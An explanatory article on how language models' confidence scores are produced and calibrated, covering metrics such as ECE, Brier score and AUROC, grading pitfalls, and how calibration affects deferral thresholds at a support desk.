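# Calibration of language models' confidence scores and its effect on deferral

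## What is a language model's confidence score, and when is it calibrated?

A language model is a computer program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from a probability distribution over its vocabulary. Its wrong answers can read as fluently as its right ones. A confidence score is a number from 0 to 1 that a system attaches to an answer, and users read it as the probability that the answer is correct. The scores are calibrated if they match how often the answers are correct, so that about 80% of the answers with a score of 0.8 are correct.

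A system can use such a score to decide which questions to answer itself. At a bank's support desk, for example, a language model might draft replies to customers. If a draft's score reaches a threshold, say 0.8, the system sends the reply; otherwise it defers, passing the question to a member of staff. The share of questions that the system answers itself is its coverage, and the error rate among those answers is its selective risk. A cascade uses the same rule between models. A small, cheap model tries every question, and the system escalates a question to a larger, more expensive model only if the small model's score falls below the threshold. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, give the example of medicine, where a diagnostic program should hand the patient over to a doctor when its confidence is low. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026)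 applies the idea to automated grading, where confident grades stand and a person reviews the rest.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

Developers build most language models in two stages. In the first, pre-training, the model learns to predict the next token across a very large body of text. The resulting base model continues documents. To get an answer from it, a researcher writes the opening of a document that an answer would naturally complete. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) use a line announcing a multiple-choice question, followed by the question, four options, and the word "Answer:".

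In the second stage, the developer trains the base model further on example conversations, and usually also on human ratings of its replies, so that it follows instructions and converses. The result is called an instruction-tuned model, and public chatbots use models of this kind. An instruction-tuned model normally receives its input in a chat template, a fixed layout that marks which text comes from the user and which from the assistant.

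A next-token predictor does best in training when its probabilities match the frequencies in the text. Training on human ratings instead rewards the preferred reply. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) note in *Just Ask for Calibration* that this encourages a model to put its probability on the most preferred answer, regardless of the relative frequency of the alternatives. In all six open models that Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense compared, the instruction-tuned version answered more questions correctly than its base model but was worse calibrated.

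### Four sources of a score

The most direct confidence score is the probability the model gives to the answer's tokens. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, give the model the question "Who was the first president of the United States?" with three lettered options, (A) Barack Obama, (B) George Washington and (C) Michael Jackson, and look at the probability of each letter as the next token. If "(B)" gets 0.93, the answer's score is 0.93. Without the letters, the probability would spread over "Washington", "George Washington, the first US president" and every other way of naming him, so each wording might score low even though nearly all the probability went to the same person.

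Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022) point out in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* that, for free-text answers, token probabilities measure uncertainty about how to phrase a claim, while the user wants to know whether the claim is true. Multiplying the probabilities also lowers the score of longer answers, so five tokens with a probability of 0.9 each score 0.59. Kim and Kang (2026) correct for length in *Same Answer, Different Confidence* by taking the geometric mean of the token probabilities, which is 0.9 in this example. A false sentence can still score high if every word fits the words before it, as in "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", an example from *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023).

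The score also depends strongly on the text before the answer. Kim and Kang kept the answers of five instruction-tuned models fixed and changed only that text. The mean token score was .149 after a bare question and .732 after the prompt that had originally produced the answers. A report of a token probability therefore needs to include the prompt.

A second source is P(True). The researcher shows the model the original question and the proposed answer, "George Washington", and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The score is the probability the model gives to "(A)". The two options stay the same however the answer is worded, so the paraphrase problem largely disappears. Papers calculate the score slightly differently. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) uses the probability of the "True" option alone, whereas *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up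 the probabilities of spelling variants of "True" and "False", such as capitalised forms and forms with a leading space. Kadavath and colleagues suspected that judging its own samples is harder for a model than judging options written by people, because its samples tend to be answers it already finds plausible.

Both of these need access to token probabilities, which many commercial models do not offer. A stated confidence can be read directly from the model's text. Lin and colleagues trained GPT-3, a model from 2020, to state its confidence after its answer. When asked for 952 − 55, it gives 897 and then "61%", or "Medium" in the version with words. Later work mostly asks for a confidence without this training. The prompt in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* includes the model's own full response and asks for a number from 0 to 100, which the researchers divide by 100.

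When a model expresses confidence in words, researchers have to decide what number a phrase like "highly likely" stands for. Tian and colleagues tried two conversions, one based on a survey of 123 people and the other on how often answers given with each phrase were correct on a separate set of questions. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues spaced seven phrases evenly between 0 and 1, so that "high" became 0.83. The resulting score therefore depends partly on the researcher's choice of conversion. Stated numbers avoid this problem, but the model still generates "90%" by the same process as any other text.

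The last source is agreement among repeated samples. The system asks the same question several times, with some randomness in the choice of tokens, and counts how often the answer comes back. In the formula of Xiong and colleagues, with M samples,

confidence = (number of samples that match the answer) / M,

so an answer that eight of ten samples repeat gets 0.8. For longer replies, where no two samples match word for word, Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, use a method called SelfCheckGPT. A separate model estimates how strongly each new sample contradicts a sentence of the original reply, and the score is one minus the average contradiction. Agreement is close kin to the answer-token probability. Tian and colleagues in fact estimate the probability of an answer by drawing ten samples and pooling those that mean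 the same, which adds up the wordings that a token probability keeps apart. The price is ten calls to the model in place of one. And a model that makes the same mistake every time will get a score of 1 for it.

### What calibration means, and how to read a reliability diagram

Guo and colleagues give the standard definition. A score is perfectly calibrated if, for every value p between 0 and 1,

P(answer is correct | score = p) = p.

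If a model's confidence scores are calibrated, we expect 80 of every 100 answers with a score of 0.8 to be correct. Calibration is defined over a set of answers because a single answer is either right or wrong, and neither result can show that a score of 0.8 was mistaken. It also depends on the mix of questions. Scores that are calibrated on trivia may be poorly calibrated on law, which is why Lin and colleagues trained their model on addition and subtraction and then tested its calibration on different kinds of arithmetic.

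With a finite number of answers, few or none will share exactly the same score, so researchers sort the answers into bins and compare the mean score in each bin with the share of correct answers. Here are invented figures for 1,000 replies from the support desk:

| Score range | Replies | Mean score | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.6 | 40 | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| 0.6–0.7 | 60 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| 0.7–0.8 | 100 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
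| 0.8–0.9 | 300 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 0.9–1.0 | 500 | 0.95 | 0.80 |

A reliability diagram plots the last column against the mean score. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, every point lies on the diagonal. Points below the diagonal indicate overconfidence, since the share of correct answers is lower than the mean score, and points above it indicate underconfidence. All five points here lie below it. In the top bin, a desk manager who trusted the scores would expect about 25 wrong replies among 500, but there are 100.

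Guo and colleagues warn that the diagram does not show how many answers each bin holds. In the table, 800 of the 1,000 replies fall in the top two bins, and the bottom point is based on only 40. A histogram of the scores next to the diagram shows these counts. Xiong and colleagues printed such histograms for four models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The stated confidences fell mostly between 80% and 100%, often in multiples of five, and accuracy in each bin was much lower than the confidence. Kadavath and colleagues instead draw the bins so that each holds the same number of predictions.

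A calibration curve averages over the questions that share a score, so a model can be calibrated on a whole set of questions but not on some groups within it. Chen and colleagues asked the model Mistral-7B for the birth dates of 5,000 people. The curve was close to the diagonal for the whole set, but not for the Indian and Chinese people in it.

### Accuracy, calibration and ranking

Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct, and computing it doesn't require confidence scores. Calibration compares the scores with that share. A third property is whether right answers get higher scores than wrong ones, which is often what people mean when they say that a model "knows when it is wrong". The usual measure of this is the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than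 chance.

Confidence scores can be well calibrated without ranking right answers above wrong ones, and the reverse is also possible. Tian and colleagues give the example of a system that guesses at random between two options and reports 50% every time. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores contain no information about which guesses are right. Now suppose a model gives 0.95 to every right answer and 0.90 to every wrong one, and 40% of its answers are right. Its calibration is very poor, but it ranks every right answer above every wrong one, so a threshold of 0.92 would send all the errors to a person and none of the right answers.

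A real model can be accurate and tolerably calibrated even when its scores barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Shen (2026), in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, collected stated confidences from eleven small instruction-tuned models. One of them, Gemma3-12B, answered 89.2% of a set of grade-school science questions correctly, and its scores differed from its accuracy by about seven percentage points on average. Its AUROC was 0.509, where 0.5 is chance. A support desk whose model had these figures could barely use the scores to find the one reply in nine that needs a second look.

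How well the confidence scores rank correct answers above incorrect ones limits how well any deferral threshold can work. A manager can choose the threshold by reading it as a probability only if the scores are calibrated. Improving the ranking doesn't necessarily improve calibration, or vice versa, and high accuracy doesn't guarantee either.

### Who decides that an answer is correct

Every quantity so far depends on someone having marked the answers. Marking can go wrong even for multiple choice, where a program only has to compare a letter with the key. Shen found that in the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA used for the study, a test built around common misconceptions, the correct option came first in all 817 questions. A program that always picks the first option would have scored 100%. After the options were shuffled, it scored 24.8%.

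Free text is much harder to grade. The simplest grader accepts only an exact match with a reference answer, so it rejects "William Henry Gates III" when the reference is "Bill Gates", an example from Chen and colleagues. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reports that exact matching marked "Hazell" wrong because the reference was "James Hazell", and that one reference answer gave the wrong number of Grand Slam titles for the tennis player Jimmy Connors. Correcting such cases raised measured accuracy by four points for a DeepSeek model and three for Claude Sonnet. It also made both models appear considerably better calibrated, because a correct answer with a high confidence score looks like overconfidence when it is marked wrong. Longer texts can also contain claims with too little evidence to judge either way, as was the case for 12 of the 100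 claims in the same paper's check of generated biographies.

More lenient graders can also distort the results. Some measure word overlap with the reference answer, while others ask a second language model whether the two answers mean the same, as Tian and colleagues did with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. In *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) compared eight confidence methods using seven graders and found that the methods' ranking depended on the grader. The ranking changed because grading errors were related to answer length, whereas random errors would only have blurred the differences between methods. The product of token probabilities falls as an answer gets longer, and a common overlap measure also penalises long answers, so this confidence score appears to predict correctness partly because both it and the grade depend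 on length. Language model graders agreed best with human labels on 450 answers. Santilli and colleagues still advise checking these graders against human judgments, and they caution that if the same model also supplies the confidence score, its grades and confidence scores may share errors.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) describes a pilot in which the researchers used exact-match labels to choose a correction for stated confidence. On 141 test answers, the corrected scores were better than the raw ones when judged by exact match, but worse when judged by human labels. The corrected scores led to too many abstentions, as one would expect when a correction is fitted to labels that mark some right answers as wrong.

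A decent model grader seems to avoid the worst grading errors. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), Qwen3-32B graded 500 answers. A manual review of the 214 that did not match a reference string confirmed its grade in 210 cases. Correcting the two clearest mistakes left the calibration errors of all three confidence sources unchanged, at .036 for a small classifier reading the model's internal activations, .191 for stated confidence and .260 for token probabilities. A handful of wrong grades could not produce differences this large between the sources.

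## How is calibration measured, and what does each measure miss?

A reliability diagram shows where a model's confidence scores differ from its accuracy, but comparing many models calls for a single number. Researchers mostly report the expected calibration error (ECE), the Brier score or the AUROC.

One example can illustrate all of these measures. Suppose the support desk's model answers 1,000 questions. It gives 600 answers a score of 0.95, and 480 of them (80%) are right. It gives the other 400 a score of 0.70, and 240 of them (60%) are right. Overall, 72% of its answers are right, and its average score is 0.85.

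### The three measures on one example

The ECE uses the same bins as a reliability diagram. It averages the gaps between mean score and share correct, weighting each gap by the bin's share of all answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |mean score in bin − share correct in bin|

The two groups fall into different bins, so the ECE is 0.6 × |0.95 − 0.80| + 0.4 × |0.70 − 0.60| = 0.13. Because it uses absolute values, the ECE doesn't show whether a model is overconfident or underconfident. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, therefore also reports the mean score minus the accuracy, which is positive for an overconfident model. Here the difference is 0.85 − 0.72 = 0.13, the same as the ECE, because both groups are overconfident. If one group were overconfident and the other underconfident, the gaps would partly cancel in this difference but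 not in the ECE.

The Brier score needs no bins. It is the mean squared difference between each score and its outcome, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier = (1/n) Σ (score − outcome)²

The Brier score is the average squared difference between an answer's confidence and its outcome, counted as 1 if right and 0 if wrong, so lower is better. At 0.95 confidence, a right answer adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.95² = 0.9025. At 0.70, the amounts are 0.09 and 0.49. For 1,000 answers, with 480 right and 120 wrong at 0.95 and 240 right and 160 wrong at 0.70, the sum is 480 × 0.0025 + 120 × 0.9025 + 240 × 0.09 + 160 × 0.49 = 209.5, which gives a Brier score of 0.2095.

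For the AUROC, we pair every right answer with every wrong one:

AUROC = P(right answer scores higher) + ½ P(the two scores are equal)

The 720 right and 280 wrong answers form 201,600 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The right answer has the higher score in 480 × 160 = 76,800 of them. Another 96,000 pairs have tied scores and count half. The AUROC is (76,800 + 48,000) / 201,600, or about 0.62.

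The table compares these scores with two ways of rescoring the same answers, and with a different model that always reports 80%.

| Scores | Accuracy | ECE | Brier | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 and 0.70, as above | 72% | 0.13 | 0.2095 | 0.62 |
| Same answers, rescored 0.80 and 0.60 | 72% | 0 | 0.1920 | 0.62 |
| Same answers, all rescored 0.72 | 72% | 0 | 0.2016 | 0.50 |
| Another model, always 0.80 | 80% | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.50 |

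The model in the last row resembles Tian and colleagues' random guesser. Its ECE is zero, but it gives every answer the same score, so the scores can't help find errors. Its AUROC of 0.50 shows this, but AUROC can't distinguish the first row from the second because it depends only on the order of the scores.

### Why the Brier score rewards the true probability

Suppose an answer has a probability q of being right, and the model reports p. The expected Brier score is

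q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on the report, and it is zero when p = q. If q is 0.7, reporting 0.7 gives an expected score of 0.21, whereas reporting 0.5 gives 0.25 and reporting 1 gives 0.30. A scoring rule is strictly proper if reporting the true probability always gives a better expected score than any other report. The other widely used example is the log loss, which is −log p for a right answer and −log(1 − p) for a wrong one.

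Some sensible-looking penalties lack this property. If the penalty is the absolute difference instead of the squared one, its expected value at q = 0.7 is 0.7 − 0.4p. An honest report of 0.7 then has an expected penalty of 0.42, while a report of complete certainty has one of only 0.30, so the rule rewards exaggeration. The ECE isn't proper either. It is zero for a model that reports 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one, but it is also zero for the model that always reports 80%.

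The Brier score's weakness is that it also depends on how hard the questions are. In the table, the uninformative model in the last row has the best Brier score only because it answers more questions correctly. *Beyond Calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) points out that a Brier score of 0.15 could come from the best possible probabilities for a noisy problem or from poor ones for an easy problem. A proper score can be split into a calibration part, a grouping loss from questions that wrongly share a confidence score, and a remainder that no model can remove. Low accuracy can also make a model look good. *Beyond the Final Layer* (2025), a study of multilingual calibration, describes a Llama 3 model whose accuracy on four-option questions in Chinese was 23.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing, and whose average confidence was 23.2%. Reporting 0.23 on every such question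 would give a Brier score of about 0.18, better than the support desk's. The study advises against interpreting calibration figures where accuracy is no better than chance.

On a fixed set of answers, however, the Brier score can reveal poor separation between right and wrong answers that the ECE misses. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compared several confidence scores on the same 842 questions, of which the models had answered 28% correctly. Stated confidence had a lower ECE than a score based on consensus between answers, but the consensus score had the best Brier score, 0.1465. After calibration, the stated scores never exceeded 0.50 in nine of the ten test settings. They stayed close to the overall accuracy, much like the constant 0.72 in the table, so they separated right answers from wrong ones poorly.

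Scores can also be informative but poorly calibrated. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested models on specialist medical questions and found that Microsoft-Decision-1 had an AUROC of 0.811 despite an ECE of 0.331. Its scores were far too high, but relabelling them with lower values could remove much of the calibration error.

### Bins, sample size and bias

ECE can depend heavily on the bins the researcher chooses. For example, a model might answer 1,000 questions, get 750 right, and give every right answer a score of 0.749 and every wrong one 0.751. With ten bins of equal width, all the scores fall in the bin from 0.7 to 0.8. The mean score is 0.7495 and the share correct is 0.75, so the ECE is 0.0005. With twenty bins, a boundary at 0.75 separates the right answers from the wrong ones, and the ECE is 0.376. The larger figure is the true one here, because the wider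 bin lets underconfidence in the right answers cancel overconfidence in the wrong ones. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) use a similar example in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*

The same example shows that the ECE is discontinuous. If every score were exactly 0.75, the true ECE would be 0, but moving the scores by 0.001 raises it to 0.376. Chidambaram, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *How Flawed Is ECE?*, characterise these jumps in general and propose a continuous alternative.

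Narrow bins have the opposite problem. They make the measurement noisy, because each holds fewer answers. If a perfectly calibrated model gives 100 answers a score of 0.8, the share correct will differ from 0.8 by about 3 percentage points on average, just by chance. With 25 answers, the average difference is about 6 points. The ECE uses the absolute values of these differences, so those in opposite directions don't cancel out, and even a perfectly calibrated model gets a positive ECE in almost any finite sample. *V-ECE* (2026) avoids this upward bias by fitting a correction on one set of answers and measuring how much it improves the scores on another. However, a poor correction makes the estimate too low.

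Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) measured the bias of ECE estimates by simulation in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*. Using the outputs of ten image classifiers, they fitted smooth curves to the distribution of scores and to the accuracy at each score. These curves define an artificial model whose true calibration error is known. The researchers then drew many samples from this model, computed the ECE of each, and compared the average with the true error.

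The usual method, 15 bins of equal width, was consistently worse than bins holding equal numbers of answers, and the bias grew as the true error shrank. No single number of bins was best, since larger samples support more of them. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (Futami and Fujisawa, 2024) later derived bounds on the bias and the number of bins that minimises it. The bias also affected the choice between corrections. Roelofs and colleagues compared three corrections on each of the ten classifiers to see which left the smallest calibration error. The usual ECE and their best estimate of the true error agreed on the best correction for only three classifiers.

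In a simulation by Roelofs and colleagues, with scores spread evenly from 0 to 1 and a 5% rate of false alarms, detecting a calibration error of 2% took more than 10,000 answers. With fewer than 500, only errors above 10% could be detected reliably. These numbers don't transfer exactly to language models, partly because the researchers averaged squared gaps and took the root, which gives large gaps more weight than the ordinary ECE does. Even so, a difference of one or two points between two models on a few hundred questions is weak evidence that one is better calibrated.

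When a language model's calibration error is large, changing the bins usually changes its ECE without changing the conclusion, but the binning matters more as the model gets closer to perfect calibration. In *Beyond the Final Layer*, Llama 3's ECE on non-English questions stayed between 22.8% and 23.3% for any number of bins from 10 to 25. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) tried five binning rules on the raw scores of a model called Laya and got ECEs between 0.133 and 0.156. After the better of two corrections, going from 5 to 20 equal-width bins raised Laya's ECE from 0.065 to 0.090. This absolute change is about the same as for the raw scores, but it is more than a third of the corrected model's 5-bin ECE.

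### What adaptive bins and smoothing change

Adaptive bins hold equal numbers of answers, so they are narrow where scores are common and wide where they are rare. Kissling, Merdjanovska and Akbik (2026), in *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing*, use 20 of these bins and call the result the adaptive calibration error. Roelofs and colleagues use the data to set the number of bins. They add adaptive bins for as long as accuracy keeps rising from each bin to the next, reasoning that a drop is probably noise. This method led to the same choice of correction as their best estimate in seven of the ten cases. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses this version for all its language models.

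Stated confidence scores are harder to bin than image classifiers' scores because most of them repeat a few values. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) found that GPT-5.2's stated scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, clustered on values such as 90, 95 and 100. Most equal-width bins were empty or nearly empty, and the ECE differed by up to about 13% of its value between 10 and 20 bins. Equal-mass bins may have to split a large group of identical scores at arbitrary points. Kissling and colleagues did not report the adaptive error for a score that counts agreement among five paraphrases, because that score takes only a handful of values.

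*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (2026) shows how much the choice of bins can matter. With 15 equal-width bins, Claude Sonnet 5's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.075, about half the 0.157 of Jev, a model with finely graded scores. With equal-mass bins, Sonnet 5's ECE rose to 0.156 and its advantage over Jev, at 0.154, disappeared, although the paper describes the ordering of the models as stable. Claude Opus 5 kept its lead, at 0.089. When a model uses only a few distinct scores, the simplest remedy is to drop the bins and compare each score with the share of answers given that score that were correct, as in the support desk example.

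Smoothing removes the bin boundaries. Blasiok and Nakkiran (2024), in *Smooth ECE*, take the difference between outcome and score for each answer and average these differences around every point t between 0 and 1, giving nearby scores more weight than distant ones:

smECE = ∫ |E[K(t, score) × (outcome − score)]| dt

K is a bell curve, adjusted at the ends of the scale, and its width determines how far the averaging reaches. A curve that is too narrow brings back the noise, and one that is too wide hides real errors. The method chooses the width automatically, in proportion to the calibration error it finds. Small changes in the scores now cause only small changes in the result, and the same averaging produces a smooth reliability diagram. In one of the paper's examples, the 15-bin ECE is 0.161 and the smoothed version is 0.138, with an uncertainty of 0.016. However, smoothing has a drawback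 for decisions, as the example of 0.749 and 0.751 below shows.

### Scoring one answer or every option

On multiple-choice questions, most studies score only the answer the model picked. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues score all four options, so each question contributes one score for the right option and three for wrong ones. Perez-Lebel and colleagues distinguish the corresponding definitions of calibration. Top-label calibration concerns only the picked answer, while classwise calibration requires each option's probability to match how often that option is correct. Joint calibration, the strictest version, requires this of the whole list of probabilities together, which takes far more data to check.

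Published calibration scores depend partly on which answer options are scored. Suppose a model gives its preferred option 0.85 and each of the other three 0.05, and the preferred option is right 70% of the time and each of the others 10%. Scoring only the preferred option gives an ECE of 0.15. Scoring all four gives 0.25 × 0.15 + 0.75 × 0.05 = 0.075, half as much for the same answers. The Brier score is 0.2325 for the preferred option alone and 0.1275 when averaged over all four. Perez-Lebel and colleagues' definition sums over the options, giving 0.51.

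Scoring every option can also raise the error. In one experiment, Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed the model each option in turn and asked how likely it was to be correct. These scores don't have to add up to 1, so a model can rate all four options highly. For the instruction-tuned Gemma 3 27B with its chat template, the ECE of the stated percentages was 0.677. The same model answered about 74% of the questions correctly, so overconfidence alone could not push the ECE of its picked answers above about 0.26. The 0.677 figure reflects how readily the model endorses wrong options it is shown. A support desk that sends one reply per question needs the ECE for picked answers.

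The number of answer options also affects measured calibration error. Kissling and colleagues computed confidence by dividing probability among a fixed list of candidate answers. OPT-6.7B, a base model, had an adaptive error of 0.154 on their main set of facts, where some questions have 60 candidates, but 0.323 on another set with four candidates per question. They attribute most of the difference to the number of candidates. When they cut part of the main set to five candidates per question, models with similar accuracy on the two sets also had similar errors on them.

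### How grading changes the numbers

When answers are free text, the researcher also has to choose a grader. The AUROC needs every answer to be marked right or wrong, but many graders give a similarity score, so the researcher has to pick a cut-off. Santilli and colleagues found published cut-offs of 0.3 and 0.5 for two measures of word overlap and 0.9 for a measure of similarity in meaning. The best cut-off varied with the task and with how wordy the answers were. Human marks can also need a cut-off. In *Beyond Calibration* (2026), which is unrelated to the paper of the same title by Perez-Lebel and colleagues, native speakers of Marathi gave partly correct answers intermediate marks, and the study used a cut-off of 0.5 to convert these to right or wrong for the AUROC.

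An overly strict grader distorts measured calibration more than measured ranking. If a grader at the support desk wrongly rejects one right answer in ten, regardless of the confidence score, the share marked correct falls from 80% to 72% in the 0.95 group and from 60% to 54% in the 0.70 group. The ECE rises from 0.13 to 0.20, though the model has not changed, while the AUROC falls only from 0.62 to 0.59.

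Grading errors that depend on the confidence score, such as the length bias described earlier, are more harmful. When Santilli and colleagues used answer length alone as a confidence method, it competed well with other methods under word-overlap grading but came last when a language model graded the answers. *Addressing Pitfalls in the Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods* (2025) shows that deliberately choosing the grader that most helps a given method can move that method up the rankings. A useful check is to repeat the calculation on only the answers where two graders agree. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* did this for 1,028 of its 1,065 items, and Laya's ECE changed only from 0.143 to 0.138.

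### What a manager can learn about a threshold

Suppose that, at the support desk, sending a wrong reply is nine times as bad as passing a right one to a member of staff. The system should send a reply only if it has at least a 90% chance of being right. A threshold of 0.9 on the raw scores sends all 600 replies marked 0.95, of which only 80% are right. If each wrong reply sent counts as a loss of 0.9 and each right reply deferred as a loss of 0.1, the total loss is 0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 240 = 132. Deferring everything would give a loss of 72. Using the miscalibrated scores therefore adds 60 units of loss per 1,000 questions, or 0.06 per question.

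Rossellini and colleagues prove that this waste never exceeds the true ECE, whatever the threshold. The manager therefore knows from an ECE of 0.13 that the waste is at most 0.13 per question, but not how large it is at a threshold of 0.9. At a threshold of 0.65, it would be only 0.02. The bound applies to the true ECE, which Rossellini and colleagues show no method can reliably estimate in general when scores vary continuously.

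Measures that are easier to estimate may offer no such protection. One of them, the distance from calibration, is how far the scores would have to move to become perfectly calibrated, and the smoothed ECE closely tracks it. For the model with scores of 0.749 and 0.751, that distance is at most 0.001, yet a threshold of 0.75 would send every wrong reply and defer every right one. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) adds that a closely related smooth measure can bound the loss only in proportion to the measure's square root, so an error of 0.01 gives a bound on the order of 0.1.

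Rossellini and colleagues propose a compromise, the cutoff calibration error. To compute it, they add up the differences between outcome and score within each interval of scores and divide by the total number of answers. The error is the largest absolute value across all intervals. An ordinary sample is enough to estimate it. The loss compared with the best rule that sends every reply above some cutoff is at most twice this error, and few managers would want any other kind of rule. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) claims that another new measure, rankECE, can also be estimated and also provides a decision guarantee.

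The AUROC can help a manager choose between two kinds of score, but not set a threshold. It is 0.62 whether the desk's scores are 0.95 and 0.70 or 0.80 and 0.60, although a threshold of 0.9 sends 600 replies in the first case and none in the second. It also requires enough errors to compare with correct answers. In *Decision and System One models in rheumatology*, four errors per language were too few to assess how well the scores ranked the answers.

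If the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the Brier score equals twice the average cost per question, in the units used above. It is therefore a reasonable way to choose between two confidence scores on the same answers before anyone has set the threshold. Once the manager has chosen 0.9, the Brier score mostly averages over thresholds the desk will never use.

For a fixed threshold, the most useful figure is the share of answers with confidence above it that are correct, which requires neither bins nor a scoring rule. Here it is 480 out of 600, or 80%, with a margin of error of about 3 percentage points. With only 100 answers above the threshold, the margin would be about 8 points. Repeating the count at every threshold gives the risk-coverage curve, which shows the system's error rate on the questions it answers itself as that share of questions changes.

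## How well calibrated are instruction-tuned models?

Instruction-tuned models are usually overconfident, and usually more so than their base models. Their published expected calibration errors (ECEs) range from about 0.02 to above 0.7, depending on the model, the source of the confidence score and the questions.

Kadavath and colleagues reported in 2022 that large base models' probabilities matched their accuracy well, but they looked only briefly at models trained on human ratings. OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 added evidence that post-training (everything a developer does to a model after pre-training) makes those probabilities less reliable.

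Tian and colleagues tested in 2023 whether stated confidence could make up for this. They used GPT-3.5, GPT-4, two versions of Claude and Llama 2 70B Chat, with three sets of free-text questions. They estimated each model's own probability by sampling ten answers and taking the frequency of the most common one. For GPT-4, that frequency had an ECE of 0.078 on TriviaQA (general knowledge), 0.219 on SciQ (science exams) and 0.445 on TruthfulQA. The percentages GPT-4 stated were better calibrated, with ECEs of 0.024, 0.201 and 0.350. On the two harder sets, SciQ and TruthfulQA, asking for four guesses with a probability for each and keeping the most probable one reduced the ECE further, to 0.056 and 0.198. This method is based on a finding in psychology that people become less overconfident if they first consider other answers.

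A lower ECE did not always mean a better ranking. Tian and colleagues also measured the area under the curve of accuracy against coverage, which is larger when the most confident answers are the most accurate. On TriviaQA, Llama 2's stated percentages had less than half the ECE of its sample frequencies (0.071 against 0.151), but also a smaller area (0.793 against 0.865). Part of the difference in area may come from the answers themselves, since the most common of ten samples is likely to be right more often than a single reply.

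Xiong and colleagues tested the stated confidence of five models, from the small Vicuna to GPT-4, on subjects including arithmetic, common sense and law. They found high overconfidence throughout, though larger models did better. A suitable prompt could lower the ECE substantially, but separating right answers from wrong ones remained hard. Methods that used the model's internal probabilities were only slightly better at this than methods that did not, with an AUROC of 0.605 against 0.522.

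### Six models before and after tuning

A chatbot's poor calibration could come from further training, the chat template, or both. According to Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues, earlier studies had tested instruction-tuned models only with the template, so nobody knew how much each contributed.

The experiment separated the effect of instruction tuning from that of the chat template, using six open models and the multiple-choice questions of MMLU. Each base model received each question as a plain document. Its instruction-tuned version received the question once in that form and once inside its chat template. In all three conditions, the confidence score came from the probabilities the model assigned to the letters A to D. The table gives the expected calibration error (ECE) for each condition and the share of wrong answers with the chat template.

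| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat template | Wrong answers with template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 21% |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 27% |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 17% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 42% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 26% |

On average, instruction tuning raised the ECE by 0.131 and the template raised it by another 0.027, so tuning accounted for about five-sixths of the increase. Accuracy rose by 3.7 percentage points with tuning and 1.1 with the template.

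The last column helps in reading the others because a model that gives every answer a score of 1 has an ECE equal to its error rate. Both Gemma models are close to that limit because, with the template, they put nearly all the probability on one letter, whether or not it is the right one. The two Llama models are overconfident by only about half their error rate. Gemma 3 27B has a far lower ECE than Gemma 3 4B, mostly because it gets fewer questions wrong.

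This reading assumes that the ECE covers only the letter the model chose. The paper describes scoring all four letters, but its figures don't fit that description. With four probabilities that add up to 1, a model that answers 58% of questions correctly can't have an average Brier score above about 0.32 across the letters, but the paper reports 0.416 for Gemma 3 4B.

Kissling and colleagues found a similar link between accuracy and calibration when they tested models on facts about people, places and works of art. Among instruction-tuned Gemma 3 models, the adaptive calibration error fell from 0.395 at 270 million parameters to 0.193 at 12 billion, while accuracy rose from 15.5% to 53.9%. They see this as a worrying sign that calibration improves mainly because accuracy does.

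The same study found a score that came much closer to accuracy. The researchers worded each fact in five ways, added up the confidence from the wordings that produced the selected answer, and divided by five, so a wording that produced a different answer counted as zero. This reduced the error from 0.193 to 0.053 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma and from 0.114 to 0.034 for Qwen3.5-9B. The method needs five times as many queries and, in this form, a fixed list of candidate answers.

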